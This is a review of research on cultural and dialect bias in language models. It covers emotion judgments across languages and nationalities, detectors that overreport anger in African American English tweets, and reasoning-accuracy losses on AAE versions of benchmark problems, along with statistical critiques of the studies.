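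When both prompts named the country, models did better in English in 35 of the 55 comparisons and better in the local language in 13, with seven ties. The advantage of English was clearest over Amharic, where nine of the 11 models did better in English. Seven models, however, did better in Spanish than in English. The size of the difference also depended on the model. GPT-4 got 54% of the Ethiopian answers right in English and only 29% in Amharic, but Gemini 1.5 Flash got 51% in both. GPT-4's low score in Amharic was therefore probably due more to its weak Amharic than to a lack of knowledge about Ethiopians.

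Naming the country in an in-language prompt raised accuracy by an average of only 1 percentage point across all 50 comparisons that Belay and colleagues' published tables allow. They report large gains for these prompts, including 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but their tables show that GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi was 41% without the country and 40% with it. With English prompts, the four commercial models gained about 3 points on average, and the smaller open models did not gain.

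CuLEmo's labels should also be read with caution. German annotators chose "neutral" for 87% of the questions. The majority label in Germany was neutral even for having your parents arrange your marriage without your input, and for getting into medical school. Germans are unlikely to feel nothing in these situations, so the annotators may have understood the task differently from those elsewhere. A program that always answered "neutral" would also beat every model on the German questions. The best model, a small one called Ministral 8B, scored 72%, and it may have done so by answering "neutral" more often than the others.

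On CEDAR's Japanese scenes with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5% with Japanese prompts, 39.3% with Arabic prompts and 44.1% with English prompts. Dai and colleagues suggest that using the local language may bring out stereotypes, and that models may reason internally through English. Neither idea explains well why Arabic prompts worked better than Japanese ones.

Part of the explanation may be that the list of possible answers changes with the language of the prompt. The Japanese list translates "amusement" as *tanoshimi*, which also covers enjoyment in general and looking forward to something. A model could reasonably choose *tanoshimi* for a scene it would call "contentment" when given the English list.

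The best language for a question can depend on the model and the culture. *MCEval* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge covering 13 cultures, found that Llama 3.3 70B did better on most of them when asked in English, but DeepSeek-V3 did better on Chinese culture when asked in Chinese. The paper links the difference to the mix of languages in each model's training data.

### Is the knowledge missing or just unused?

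A model that misjudges how Japanese people feel may never have learned how they feel, or may have learned it but failed to use it when asked in Japanese. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, distinguished between these possibilities in a simpler case, units of measurement. They wrote conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as a mention of buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac. They then asked the model about a picture, for example what temperature it showed, and checked whether the answer was in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

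With one clue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. But their choice of units improved much more slowly. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units about as reliably as they identified the country, so they had the necessary information but hadn't been using it. Even with this instruction, smaller models were still less reliable at choosing units than at identifying the country.

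Naming the country helped very little in CuLEmo. If emotion worked the same way as units, it should have helped a lot, because the model no longer had to infer the country. Units are also much easier, since a country has one official temperature scale but no standard emotional response to something like kissing relatives.

Newer models have a similar problem even when the prompt specifies the culture. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, August 2026) tested 16 models on the emotions that 6,792 artworks evoke in native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. Only 13.6% of the artworks had the same majority emotion in all three groups. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 49.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% for English speakers, 41.8% for Chinese speakers and 32.0% for Arabic speakers. For comparison, the majority emotion averaged 71% of the votes from English speakers, 76%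 from Chinese speakers and 70% from Arabic speakers.

These scores aren't comparable with CEDAR's, because the task is different and there are nine categories instead of 14. The researchers also kept only artworks on which each group had a majority, so the test leaves out the artworks that most divided people within a group.

Chen and colleagues then tried giving the models the missing information. They used the training part of the dataset to compile a list of things that appear in pictures, such as a full moon. For each one, the list gave the emotion most often associated with it in each culture and an explanation written by a model. Adding the relevant entries to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.8% to 61.5% for Chinese speakers, but only from 32.0% to 37.8% for Arabic speakers and from 58.6% to 60.7% for English speakers.

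Further training on the labels worked better still, raising Qwen3.6-27B's overall score from 44.8% to 68.5%. For Chinese speakers it reached 76.9%, about the same as the average share of votes for the majority emotion. This suggests that earlier scores were low partly because models lacked information, and that the task isn't too subjective for models to do well. But a model can also score higher by learning that one group uses a particular label more often, without learning why. The training made the models' explanations worse, which is consistent with this.

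A better test of whether a model lacks cultural knowledge or has it but doesn't use it would also measure how well the model handles the language in general. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) does this with 79 models and 14 languages, using some questions that need local cultural knowledge and others that don't, each in the local language and in English. Suppose a model scores 20 points lower in Swahili than in English on the general questions, but only 10 points lower on the cultural ones. Swahili has helped it reach cultural knowledge, but its weakness in the language hides the benefit. CEDAR and CuLEmo have no such general questions, so when a model does worse in the local language, they can't show whether the cause is language or culture.

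### Playing a person from another country

Researchers can tell a model to play someone of a particular nationality instead of changing the language. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) did this with 110 nationalities and four fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini. The situations given to the models came from ISEAR, a 1990s survey in which students from many countries described times they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt.

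The models responded to the same situations while playing people of different nationalities, so any differences came from the nationality they were assigned. They attributed shame more often to people from Asia-Pacific countries, and fear and joy more often to people from African ones. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 3B answered shame when playing a Chinese person and cited Confucian family values. When playing an American, it answered anxiety and talked about the relationship. The same model sometimes refused to answer, most often for Asia-Pacific countries. When playing a North Korean, it refused to respond even to a story about a father coming home after a long illness.

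Kamruzzaman and colleagues call these patterns stereotypes. Some may reflect real tendencies, since Japanese speakers chose embarrassment almost twice as often as English speakers for CEDAR's texts, but it is wrong to apply a tendency to every situation and every person. Models seem to err in both directions. Those that answered in Japanese without an assigned nationality produced too little embarrassment, while those playing someone from Asia may attribute shame too readily. The studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

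When the researchers limited the models to ISEAR's seven emotions, they could compare the answers with what the students had reported. The models identified joy with 85% to 98% accuracy, depending on the country. Accuracy for shame ranged from 20% for Australia and the United States to 65% for Malawi. But each country's students had described different events, so the Malawian stories may just have been clearer.

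Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tested the effects of the writer's country and the reader's country separately. They took 350 ISEAR stories from each of 15 countries and prompted six models to judge the emotion in every story as a reader from each of the 15, which produced 472,500 answers. The writer's country mattered much more than the reader's. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged from 62% for Chinese stories to 80% for Austrian and Malawian ones, but only from 72% to 75% across the 15 reader nationalities.

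Having a model play a reader from the same country as the story helped in some cases. GPT-4o got 67% of the Chinese stories right when it played a Chinese reader, 5 points above its average for those stories. Across all 15 countries, however, its accuracy with matching nationalities was 74%, the same as its overall average.

Turdubaeva and Lee's recommendation that systems consider where a message comes from seems sensible, but the test can't show how well the models imitated readers. It counts an answer as correct if it names the emotion the writer reported. If Indian readers would take a Swiss student's story about shame to be about sadness, a model that perfectly imitated an Indian reader would lose a point. The stories were also all in English, many of them translated, so a country's stories may be hard to classify because they are brief or awkwardly translated, rather than because of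 cultural differences in emotion.

### Emotion in African languages

Swahili and Amharic are the only sub-Saharan African languages in CEDAR and CuLEmo. Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range in *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages*. They analysed existing social media posts and news headlines that people had labelled for emotion, but didn't test any models. In the combined data, anger and disgust often appeared together, as did sadness and fear, while joy rarely appeared with a negative emotion.

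The balance between positive and negative texts varied widely between languages. In Nigerian Pidgin, 55.3% of texts were negative, compared with 9.1% in isiXhosa. This doesn't show that isiXhosa speakers are happier. In isiXhosa, 66.2% of texts were positive, but in isiZulu, a closely related language with texts from the same source, only 15.3% were positive and 72.3% were neutral. Ahmad and colleagues found this surprising and had no explanation for it. Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese are unrelated but had almost identical figures, perhaps because their texts had the same origin.

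Differences like these can still cause an emotion detector to make errors. A detector trained on the isiXhosa texts might predict positive emotion too often in isiZulu texts, even if speakers of the two languages feel similarly about the same events. Testing whether they do would require showing both groups the same scenes. Twelve of the 15 languages appear in neither CEDAR nor CuLEmo.

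## Why do emotion detectors see anger in African American English?

Emotion detectors label the feelings in a text, and people use them on product reviews, in mental health chatbots and to study public opinion. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on tweets from Los Angeles. The four most accurate were more than twice as likely to wrongly report anger when a tweet was dense in African American English (AAE). SpanEmo, a popular detector built on the language model BERT, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on tweets with little or no AAE and 60% on tweets dense in it.

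### Scoring a tweet for dialect

The researchers started with 5.8 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They dropped very short tweets and those with links, which left 2.7 million. They then gave each tweet a dialect density score to find the ones in AAE.

*Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (2022), whose method for speech they adapted, gives a common definition of density as the number of dialect features divided by the number of words. Dorn and colleagues instead averaged over 15 types of feature, including habitual "be", "ain't", slang such as "finna", and "done" before a verb to mark a completed action. They first put each feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

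normalised value = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

Here *x* is the tweet's raw value for that feature, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the dataset.

The invented tweet "She ain't here, she done left already" uses "ain't" once and this "done" once. If the most that any tweet in the dataset contains is two uses of "ain't" and one of this "done", the value for "ain't" is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0.5, and the value for "done" is 1. If the other 13 features are absent, the density is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. The researchers treated tweets with a density of 0.07 or more as dense in AAE, so this one qualifies. A single feature at its maximum gives 1 / 15, or about 0.067, so a tweet needs at least two features to qualify.

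The software sometimes detects dialect features that aren't there. It looks for a missing copula by searching for a pronoun followed by an adjective, as in "he nice", so it also flags "it made me happy". Still, the score correlated at 0.68 with the share of Black residents in the neighbourhood a tweet came from, so it does seem to reflect actual use of the dialect.

### Who decided what was angry?

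The researchers drew a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dense in AAE. Twelve annotators, including four of the researchers, rated the tweets for seven emotions on a scale from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong). Three of the twelve were African Americans fluent in AAE, and they alone determined the labels for the AAE-dense tweets. All twelve shared the labeling of the rest.

This rule exists because outsiders can misread a tweet. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which often signals banter among African Americans. According to Sauter (2013), in *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*, people also recognise emotions in faces and voices more accurately when these come from their own cultural group, either because they have learned the same emotional "dialect" or because they try harder. Race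 alone may not be enough to produce this advantage. Reyes, Segal and Moulson (2018), in *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization*, tested South Asian and white Canadians from the Toronto area on posed faces, and neither group recognised emotions more accurately in its own members.

In-group annotators reported nearly every emotion more often than the other annotators did, whatever the dialect. The exception was disgust in AAE-dense tweets, which the other annotators reported more often. In-group annotators also agreed with each other more about anger, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 against 0.50 for the others (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

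### False anger and missed joy

The table gives each detector's error rate on AAE-dense tweets divided by its error rate on the other tweets, which the researchers treat as MAE. A dash means they give no figure.

| Detector | Anger reported where there was none | Disgust reported where there was none | Joy missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa trained on emotion labels | 2.3 | 2.5 | – |
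| SpanEmo | 2.3 | – | 1.8 |

A model can have a high ratio and still have a fairly low error rate. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had an average false positive rate for anger of 12%, which implies roughly 7% on MAE and 20% on AAE. It missed 9% of joyful tweets on average, which implies roughly 4% on MAE and 15% on AAE. SpanEmo had a smaller ratio for anger but a far larger gap between the dialects, at 35 percentage points.

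The researchers counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it 0.05 or higher. This low threshold probably raised SpanEmo's false positive rates on both kinds of tweet. But GPT-4o mini, which names emotions directly without a threshold, had an even higher ratio.

None of this was visible in the overall scores. Averaged over all emotions, SpanEmo's precision (the share of its positive labels that were correct) was 0.35 on AAE-dense tweets and 0.33 on the whole sample.

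The researchers also ran the cheaper models on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results by neighbourhood. Predicted anger rose with the share of Black residents (*r* = 0.27, the median across models) and fell with the share of white residents (*r* = −0.51). Predicted joy fell slightly with the share of Black residents (*r* = −0.10) and rose with the share of white residents.

A correlation of 0.27 means that the share of Black residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger. Nobody labelled these 2.7 million tweets, so the correlation can't show that the anger was false. People also tweet from places where they don't live, and the median includes versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek that barely beat chance at matching human labels on the smaller sample. The correlation is still a warning to researchers who use tweets to estimate an area's well-being, because a detector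 that mislabels AAE as angry would make Black neighbourhoods look angrier than they are.

### Is it the swearing?

Dorn and colleagues suggest that the detectors rely too much on profanity. Two of the 15 features in the density score involve profanity. One is the n-word, which AAE speakers often use without hostility. The other is "ass" as a kind of pronoun or intensifier. "I divorced his ass" means "I divorced him", and a "random-ass bar" is a very random bar. Some African American speakers also embellish a plain sentence to make it more entertaining, so that "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed". If such words appear mostly in angry text in a detector's training data, the detector will tend to label them as anger.

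To test this, the researchers fitted linear regressions that predicted each annotator's and each model's labels from the dialect features. The larger a feature's coefficient, the more the labels changed when it was present. These are the average sizes of the statistically significant coefficients, across all the emotions:

| Feature | In-group annotators | Other annotators | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
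| The n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| "Ass" as pronoun or intensifier | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The n-word clearly affected the other annotators more than the in-group annotators. It affected the models only slightly more than the in-group, and "ass" affected the models somewhat more. With only three in-group annotators, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The explanation also fits some detectors better than others. Together, the dialect features accounted for 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, 20% in the in-group annotators' and 17% in GPT-4o mini's. If GPT-4o mini's false anger came mainly from overreacting to these features, they should explain more of the variation in its labels than in the in-group annotators'.

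The models may also have learned from people who misread AAE. The four better detectors generally agreed more with the other annotators than with the in-group annotators about anger, joy and disgust. Listeners can also link race with emotion. Rutgers' *The Implications of Sounding Like a Stereotype* (2022) describes an experiment in which people heard single words from one AAE speaker and one speaker of standard English. They rated the AAE voice as most Black when it was neutral or angry, and the other voice as most white when it was happy. If annotators make the same associations when they read text, a detector trained on their labels will reproduce them, which is also a concern with toxicity labels.

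### Better prompts and a model built for Black users

Changing the prompt barely changed the generative models' average F1 score. The researchers first gave the models three labelled tweets as examples, then added explanations. They chose tweets that the researchers who didn't speak AAE had misunderstood, and the researchers who did speak it wrote the explanations.

The average hides a change in how GPT-4o mini labelled anger. When given examples, the model labelled fewer tweets as angry. Its precision for anger rose from 0.65 to 0.73, while the share of angry tweets it identified fell from 0.84 to 0.76. These figures combine tweets in both dialects, so it is unclear whether the gap between them narrowed.

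Latimer is a commercial system built on OpenAI's models that aims to better represent the history and culture of Black and brown people. Its ratios were slightly lower than GPT-4o mini's, at 2.6 versus 2.8 for false anger and 3.5 versus 4.0 for missed joy. Dorn and colleagues conclude that training on diverse, community-driven texts makes a model fairer. But the differences in these ratios are small for a sample of 875 tweets, and Latimer's overall F1 score was slightly lower (0.56 versus 0.59).

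It is also unclear whether Latimer's developers trained the model on such texts. The researchers describe it as fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. In AdMonsters' *John Pasmore’s Inclusive ChatGPT Alternative, Latimer, Champions the Fight Against AI Bias*, Latimer's chief executive instead describes a database that supplies relevant documents to an unchanged OpenAI model. The documents include textbooks, dissertations and the archive of a Black-owned newspaper. They could help the model answer a question about Black history, but there is little reason to expect them to help it judge the tone of a tweet. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what training on AAE would achieve.

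### Could the study's design have produced the gap?

About three quarters of the AAE-dense tweets had two annotators each and the rest had only one, while the other tweets averaged 3.4. If annotators overlook some real anger in AAE, a detector that correctly identifies it is counted as producing a false positive.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose SpanEmo treats both dialects alike, catching 90% of angry tweets and wrongly marking 25% of the others. Of 100 tweets in AAE, 40 are really angry, but the annotators miss *m* of them. The measured false positive rate is then

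(0.25 × 60 + 0.9 × *m*) / (60 + *m*)

If the in-group annotators miss 10 angry tweets, SpanEmo's rate rises from 25% to 34%. Even if they miss all 40, it rises only to 51%, still below the 60% that the researchers measured. Missed anger is therefore unlikely to have created SpanEmo's gap by itself. It could more easily explain GPT-4o mini's gap. If that model catches 80% of angry tweets and wrongly marks 7% of the others, the annotators would need to miss only 13 of the 40 to raise its rate to 20%. Their good agreement about anger makes so many oversights unlikely, though all three could overlook the same kinds of anger.

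Using different annotators for the two kinds of tweet probably made the anger gap smaller. In-group annotators reported anger more readily than the others did, and the more tweets people label as angry, the fewer chances a detector has to report anger wrongly. Extra joy labels have the opposite effect, because they give the detector more joyful tweets to miss. When annotators completely disagreed, the researchers counted the emotion as present, which they did for joy in eight AAE-dense tweets. Since GPT-4o mini missed few joyful tweets, a handful of doubtful labels could account for much of its fourfold ratio. The in-group annotators also labelled some of the MAE tweets, so comparing the dialects using only their labels would be fairer, though it would cover fewer tweets.

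The profanity in the density score is a more serious problem, because it could create a gap between the two halves of the sample. A tweet with the n-word and one "random-ass" can count as dense in AAE even if its grammar is mainstream. If detectors mislabel swearing as anger regardless of dialect, and the AAE half contains more swearing, they will produce more false reports of anger there even if AAE grammar has no effect on their output. People who write this way would still get the wrong labels, but the remedy would be different. Errors in detecting the dialect narrow the gap, since MAE tweets misplaced in the AAE half make the two halves more alike.

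The age of the tweets could skew the results in either direction. Both the models and the annotators may misread slang from 2012, which is probably more common in the AAE half because it counts towards the score. The two halves may also differ in subject. A complaint about a bus is easier to mistake for anger than a tweet about lunch, so if one half contains more complaints, it will produce more false positives regardless of dialect.

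### The same message in both dialects

Writing each message in both dialects removes differences in subject. In an early example, *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020) found that sentiment classifiers rated AAE as more negative than MAE with the same intent. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), Törnberg tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 20 short messages in MAE and converted them using nine features of AAE, none involving profanity, such as habitual "be", "ain't" and "gon'" for the future.

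All 19 models labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Profanity therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in these models, and the problem extends beyond the older detectors that Dorn and colleagues tested.

However, Törnberg's messages all expressed confrontation or frustration, so "angry" may often have been a reasonable answer in both dialects. The result therefore doesn't show how often the models would detect anger in a friendly message. He also added the dialect features systematically, which may have made them more frequent than in ordinary writing. His experiment isolates the effect of dialect better than the Los Angeles tweets do, but the tweets are closer to the text that detectors are used on in practice.

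### Faces and voices

Models can also associate anger with Black people when there is no dialect to interpret. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) asked four open models that accept images how a person would feel in 2,100 situations. When the prompt named the person's race, the models gave "anger" as the answer about 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people in the same situations. The differences were smaller when the only clue to race was a photograph of a neutral face. These results raise the possibility that some models treat AAE as a sign of the writer's race and apply a stereotype, in addition to misreading the words.

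Systems that read emotion from faces have shown a similar bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, includes a 2018 experiment on photographs of professional basketball players. Face++, a commercial facial recognition service, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) examined faces that two newer models had labelled with a negative emotion such as anger or sadness. Of those that observers saw as Black, 33% were smiling, compared with 23.4% of those they saw as white. The figure for Southeast Asian faces was 37.7%, so this error isn't specific to Black people.

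The evidence from voices is weaker. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained two speech models to recognise emotion in recordings by actors and estimated how much age, sex, race and ethnicity contributed to the models' errors. Race contributed little overall, but for anger it contributed more than age, sex or ethnicity in both models, with larger errors for speakers who weren't white. Their measure combines missed anger with false detections, so it can't show whether the models detected too much anger in these voices or too little.

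## How much accuracy do models lose on African American English, and where does the loss arise?

ReDial, the set of paired problems from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), makes the effect of dialect easier to measure because a maths problem has one right answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a tweet is angry. Every model in the original test did worse in AAE. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test in August 2026 with newer models and found smaller but persistent losses. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in MAE and 88.0% in AAE.

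### One problem in two dialects

ReDial's problems come from seven existing tests and cover maths, logic, coding and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the problems in AAE and were told to sound natural and keep every number and condition. Those with a background in computer science rewrote the coding problems. A second AAE speaker checked that each rewrite sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that it was still correct. GPT-4o then flagged possible mistakes for a person to review.

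In one problem, a school will pay for half of a $300 trip. The question is "How much money is John missing if he has $50" in MAE and "How much money John be missin' if he got $50" in AAE. The answer to both is $100.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the 2024 models averaged 59.7% accuracy in MAE and 52.9% in AAE. The loss was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. About 80% of that loss came from the planning problems, which list the steps of a task and ask for the shortest time to finish it. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its overall loss shrank to 4.3 points. OpenAI's o1, which always reasons before answering, lost 2.6 points.

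Some errors came from misunderstood instructions. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general statement rather than an instruction to use that name. Telling models to first rephrase the problem in standard English usually helped, but their AAE scores still didn't reach their ordinary MAE scores, and the answers became longer and more expensive.

### The results for newer models

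Yang rebuilt the dataset with 1,200 problems, removing duplicates, correcting errors and rewording some instructions. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2024. The table gives percentages averaged over the four kinds of problem.

| Model | MAE, step by step | AAE, step by step | Loss in points | Loss without step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (larger version) | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
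| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning made all the models much more accurate, but it didn't reduce their average loss on African American English, which was 3.5 points with reasoning and 3.3 without. The same loss also matters more for a model that makes few errors. GPT-5.5 lost 3.1 points, which raised its error rate from 8.9% to 12.0%, or about a third more mistakes.

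Yang used McNemar's test to check whether losses like these could be due to chance. The test ignores problems that a model gets right in both dialects or wrong in both. If the model gets *b* problems right only in MAE and *c* right only in AAE, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If dialect made no difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The published scores imply that GPT-5.5 got 117 problems wrong in MAE and 154 in AAE, so *b* − *c* is 37. *b* + *c* is at most 271, the total if the model never missed the same problem in both dialects, so the statistic is at least about 5.1. The loss is therefore significant by this standard, as are the losses for GPT-5.5 Mini and the larger Qwen3. Gemma 3 27B got only about 19 more problems wrong in AAE than in MAE, so its loss would be significant only if it missed in AAE at least about 90% of the problems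 it missed in MAE. Testing many models at once makes a false positive more likely, and these calculations don't correct for that.

### Is it the dialect or the rewriting?

Rewriting a problem in AAE can accidentally change its meaning. In one of ReDial's logic problems, the MAE version states that "All bears in zoos are not wild", while the AAE version states that they "ain't considered wild". Both add that some bears live in zoos and ask whether it follows that not all bears are wild. This follows from the MAE version, but a strict reader of the AAE version could object that a bear that isn't considered wild may still be wild. A model that rejected the conclusion for this reason would lose a point.

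GPT-5.5's loss is only 37 problems, so a few dozen flawed rewrites could explain it. But flawed rewrites should hurt the strongest models most, because those models would otherwise have solved nearly all of the affected problems. Instead, Llama 3 8B, which had the lowest starting score, lost the most.

Models may also have seen the MAE problems during training, since they come from public tests, and this could raise their MAE scores. Yang's other comparisons make this less likely to be the main cause of the loss. In one test, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while translating the MAE problems or adding random typing errors or capital letters lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points, even though a translation changes every word.

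The two versions also differ in formality. The MAE problems are written in a textbook style, but an AAE rewrite may begin "Aight, Listen. Say you got a list of numbers yeah?" Some of the loss may come from this casual style, which MAE speakers can use too. To separate style from dialect, researchers could ask MAE speakers to rewrite the same problems just as casually in MAE.

### Larger losses on knowledge questions

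Tests of knowledge have found larger losses, though with older models. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to rewrite 2,850 multiple-choice questions in AAE. The questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and maths. On a separate set of logic problems, it fell by less than 2 points. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, converted multiple-choice questions into several dialects and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%.

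Zhou and colleagues checked their conversions by turning the AAE back into MAE, and 93.7% kept the same meaning. Even if the other 6.3% all became unanswerable, they would account for less than half of GPT-4 Turbo's loss in social science.

The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in AAE. On a 100-point readability scale, where a higher score means easier reading, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 40.5 for MAE questions and 48.5 for AAE questions. Zhou and colleagues worry that simpler explanations mean less sophisticated help. The model could also have been matching the tone of a more informal question, which some users might like.

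### Does the trouble start with the tokens?

A model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three ("build", "in" and the apostrophe). Developers choose tokens by finding common sequences in a large collection of text, so rarer spellings tend to break into more pieces.

Yang compared tokenizers on tweets in AAE and versions that people had rewritten in MAE. The AAE tweets needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word, or about seven more for a 100-word message, which makes AAE slightly more expensive for users who pay by the token. However, computer-generated Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than MAE.

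To test whether the tokenizer causes the loss in accuracy, Yang gave nine models the ReDial problems one character at a time. "Building" and "buildin'" then each become eight tokens, so neither spelling benefits from a ready-made token. If the usual tokenization caused the loss, the gap between the dialects should have shrunk, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

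The way a tokenizer splits a question when a model answers it therefore doesn't explain the gap. Splitting during training could still contribute, because these models learned from ordinary tokens and Yang didn't retrain them. A model that saw "buildin'" in fragments throughout training might have learned less about the word, and switching to characters afterwards wouldn't fix that.

A simple classifier could also tell from the models' internal representations whether a problem was in AAE or MAE. It was right at least 99% of the time when the text was split into ordinary tokens, and at least 86% of the time when it was split into characters. This isn't evidence of unfair treatment, because a model has to distinguish the dialects to understand that "be" means something different in AAE.

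### How surprising is a sentence?

A model's loss, or prediction error, on a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39.

Yang tested nine models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and found that their average loss on ReDial was about 0.56 nats higher for AAE than for MAE. Since *e*^0.56 is about 1.75, the models typically gave the next token in an MAE problem 1.75 times the probability they gave the next token in an AAE one. For the tweets, the ratio was almost three. The tweets are useful evidence because AAE speakers wrote them, but the people who rewrote them in MAE may also have removed abbreviations and typing errors that would be hard to predict in any dialect.

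Models find AAE text harder to predict than MAE text, but that doesn't explain the whole loss in accuracy. When Yang randomly deleted 15% of the characters in the MAE problems, they became harder to predict than the AAE versions, yet accuracy fell less than it did with AAE. The earlier ReDial paper, from 2024, reported a similar result. Even after typing errors made the MAE problems as hard to predict as the AAE ones, the larger models tested still did worse in AAE.

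Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers either. Yang used an embedding model to compare the tweets with their MAE rewrites and found an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Within the language models, AAE problems were also closer to their MAE originals than translations were, but the models answered the translations more accurately.

### Do the two dialects teach a model different things?

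The gradient is the full list of changes that training on a text would make to a model's internal numbers. Researchers can compare two gradients, *g* and *h*, by their cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and not their lengths:

similarity = (*g* · *h*) / (|*g*| × |*h*|)

For a model with only two internal numbers, gradients of (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a similarity of 1 because they point the same way, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) have a similarity of 0.

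The method comes from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which compared web documents with altered copies and translations. In weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation. In stronger models, texts with the same meaning increasingly produced similar gradients.

Yang found an average similarity of 0.35 between the MAE and AAE versions of the same ReDial problem, compared with 0.57 between two unrelated MAE problems. Yang concludes that changing the dialect disturbs training more than changing the content completely, and that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated MAE text.

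This conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because the MAE problems share a style and many standard phrases, so even unrelated ones have similar gradients. Suppose that 57% of a gradient's squared length comes from the style of its dialect, 35% from the problem's content and 8% from its particular wording. Suppose also that these parts are independent and the two dialects' styles have nothing in common. Two unrelated MAE problems then share only their style and have a similarity of 0.57, while an MAE problem and its AAE version share only their content and have a similarity of 0.35. These match Yang's figures, even though the model in this example learns the same content from both dialects.

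Yang's controls also suggest that the baseline is too high. Replacing 5% of the characters in an MAE problem reduced its similarity to the original to 0.50, which is also below 0.57. But a problem with a few typing errors should still share more meaning with the original than an unrelated problem does. A better baseline would compare an MAE problem with the AAE version of a different problem. If matched pairs were more similar than these mismatched ones, the models would be detecting the shared meaning.

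A different gradient may not be a bad thing. A model that has learned little AAE still has something to learn from an AAE text, so that text's gradient should differ from that of a familiar MAE text. The similarity of a pair's gradients was also almost uncorrelated with whether the model answered both versions correctly (*r* = −0.013). Yang trained no models, so the experiment can't show that these differences cause the later loss in accuracy.

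### How little of the training data is in AAE?

The most obvious explanation for the higher loss is that models see very little AAE during training. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text with a classifier that estimates whether a document is in AAE. The share of documents classified as AAE ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% in general-purpose collections, and was 0.0009% in one that keeps mainly educational pages.

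These figures are rough. Three AAE speakers checked samples of the documents that the classifier had selected from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, and in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or the names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAE could therefore be even lower, although the classifier would also miss a few lines of AAE in a document written mostly in MAE.

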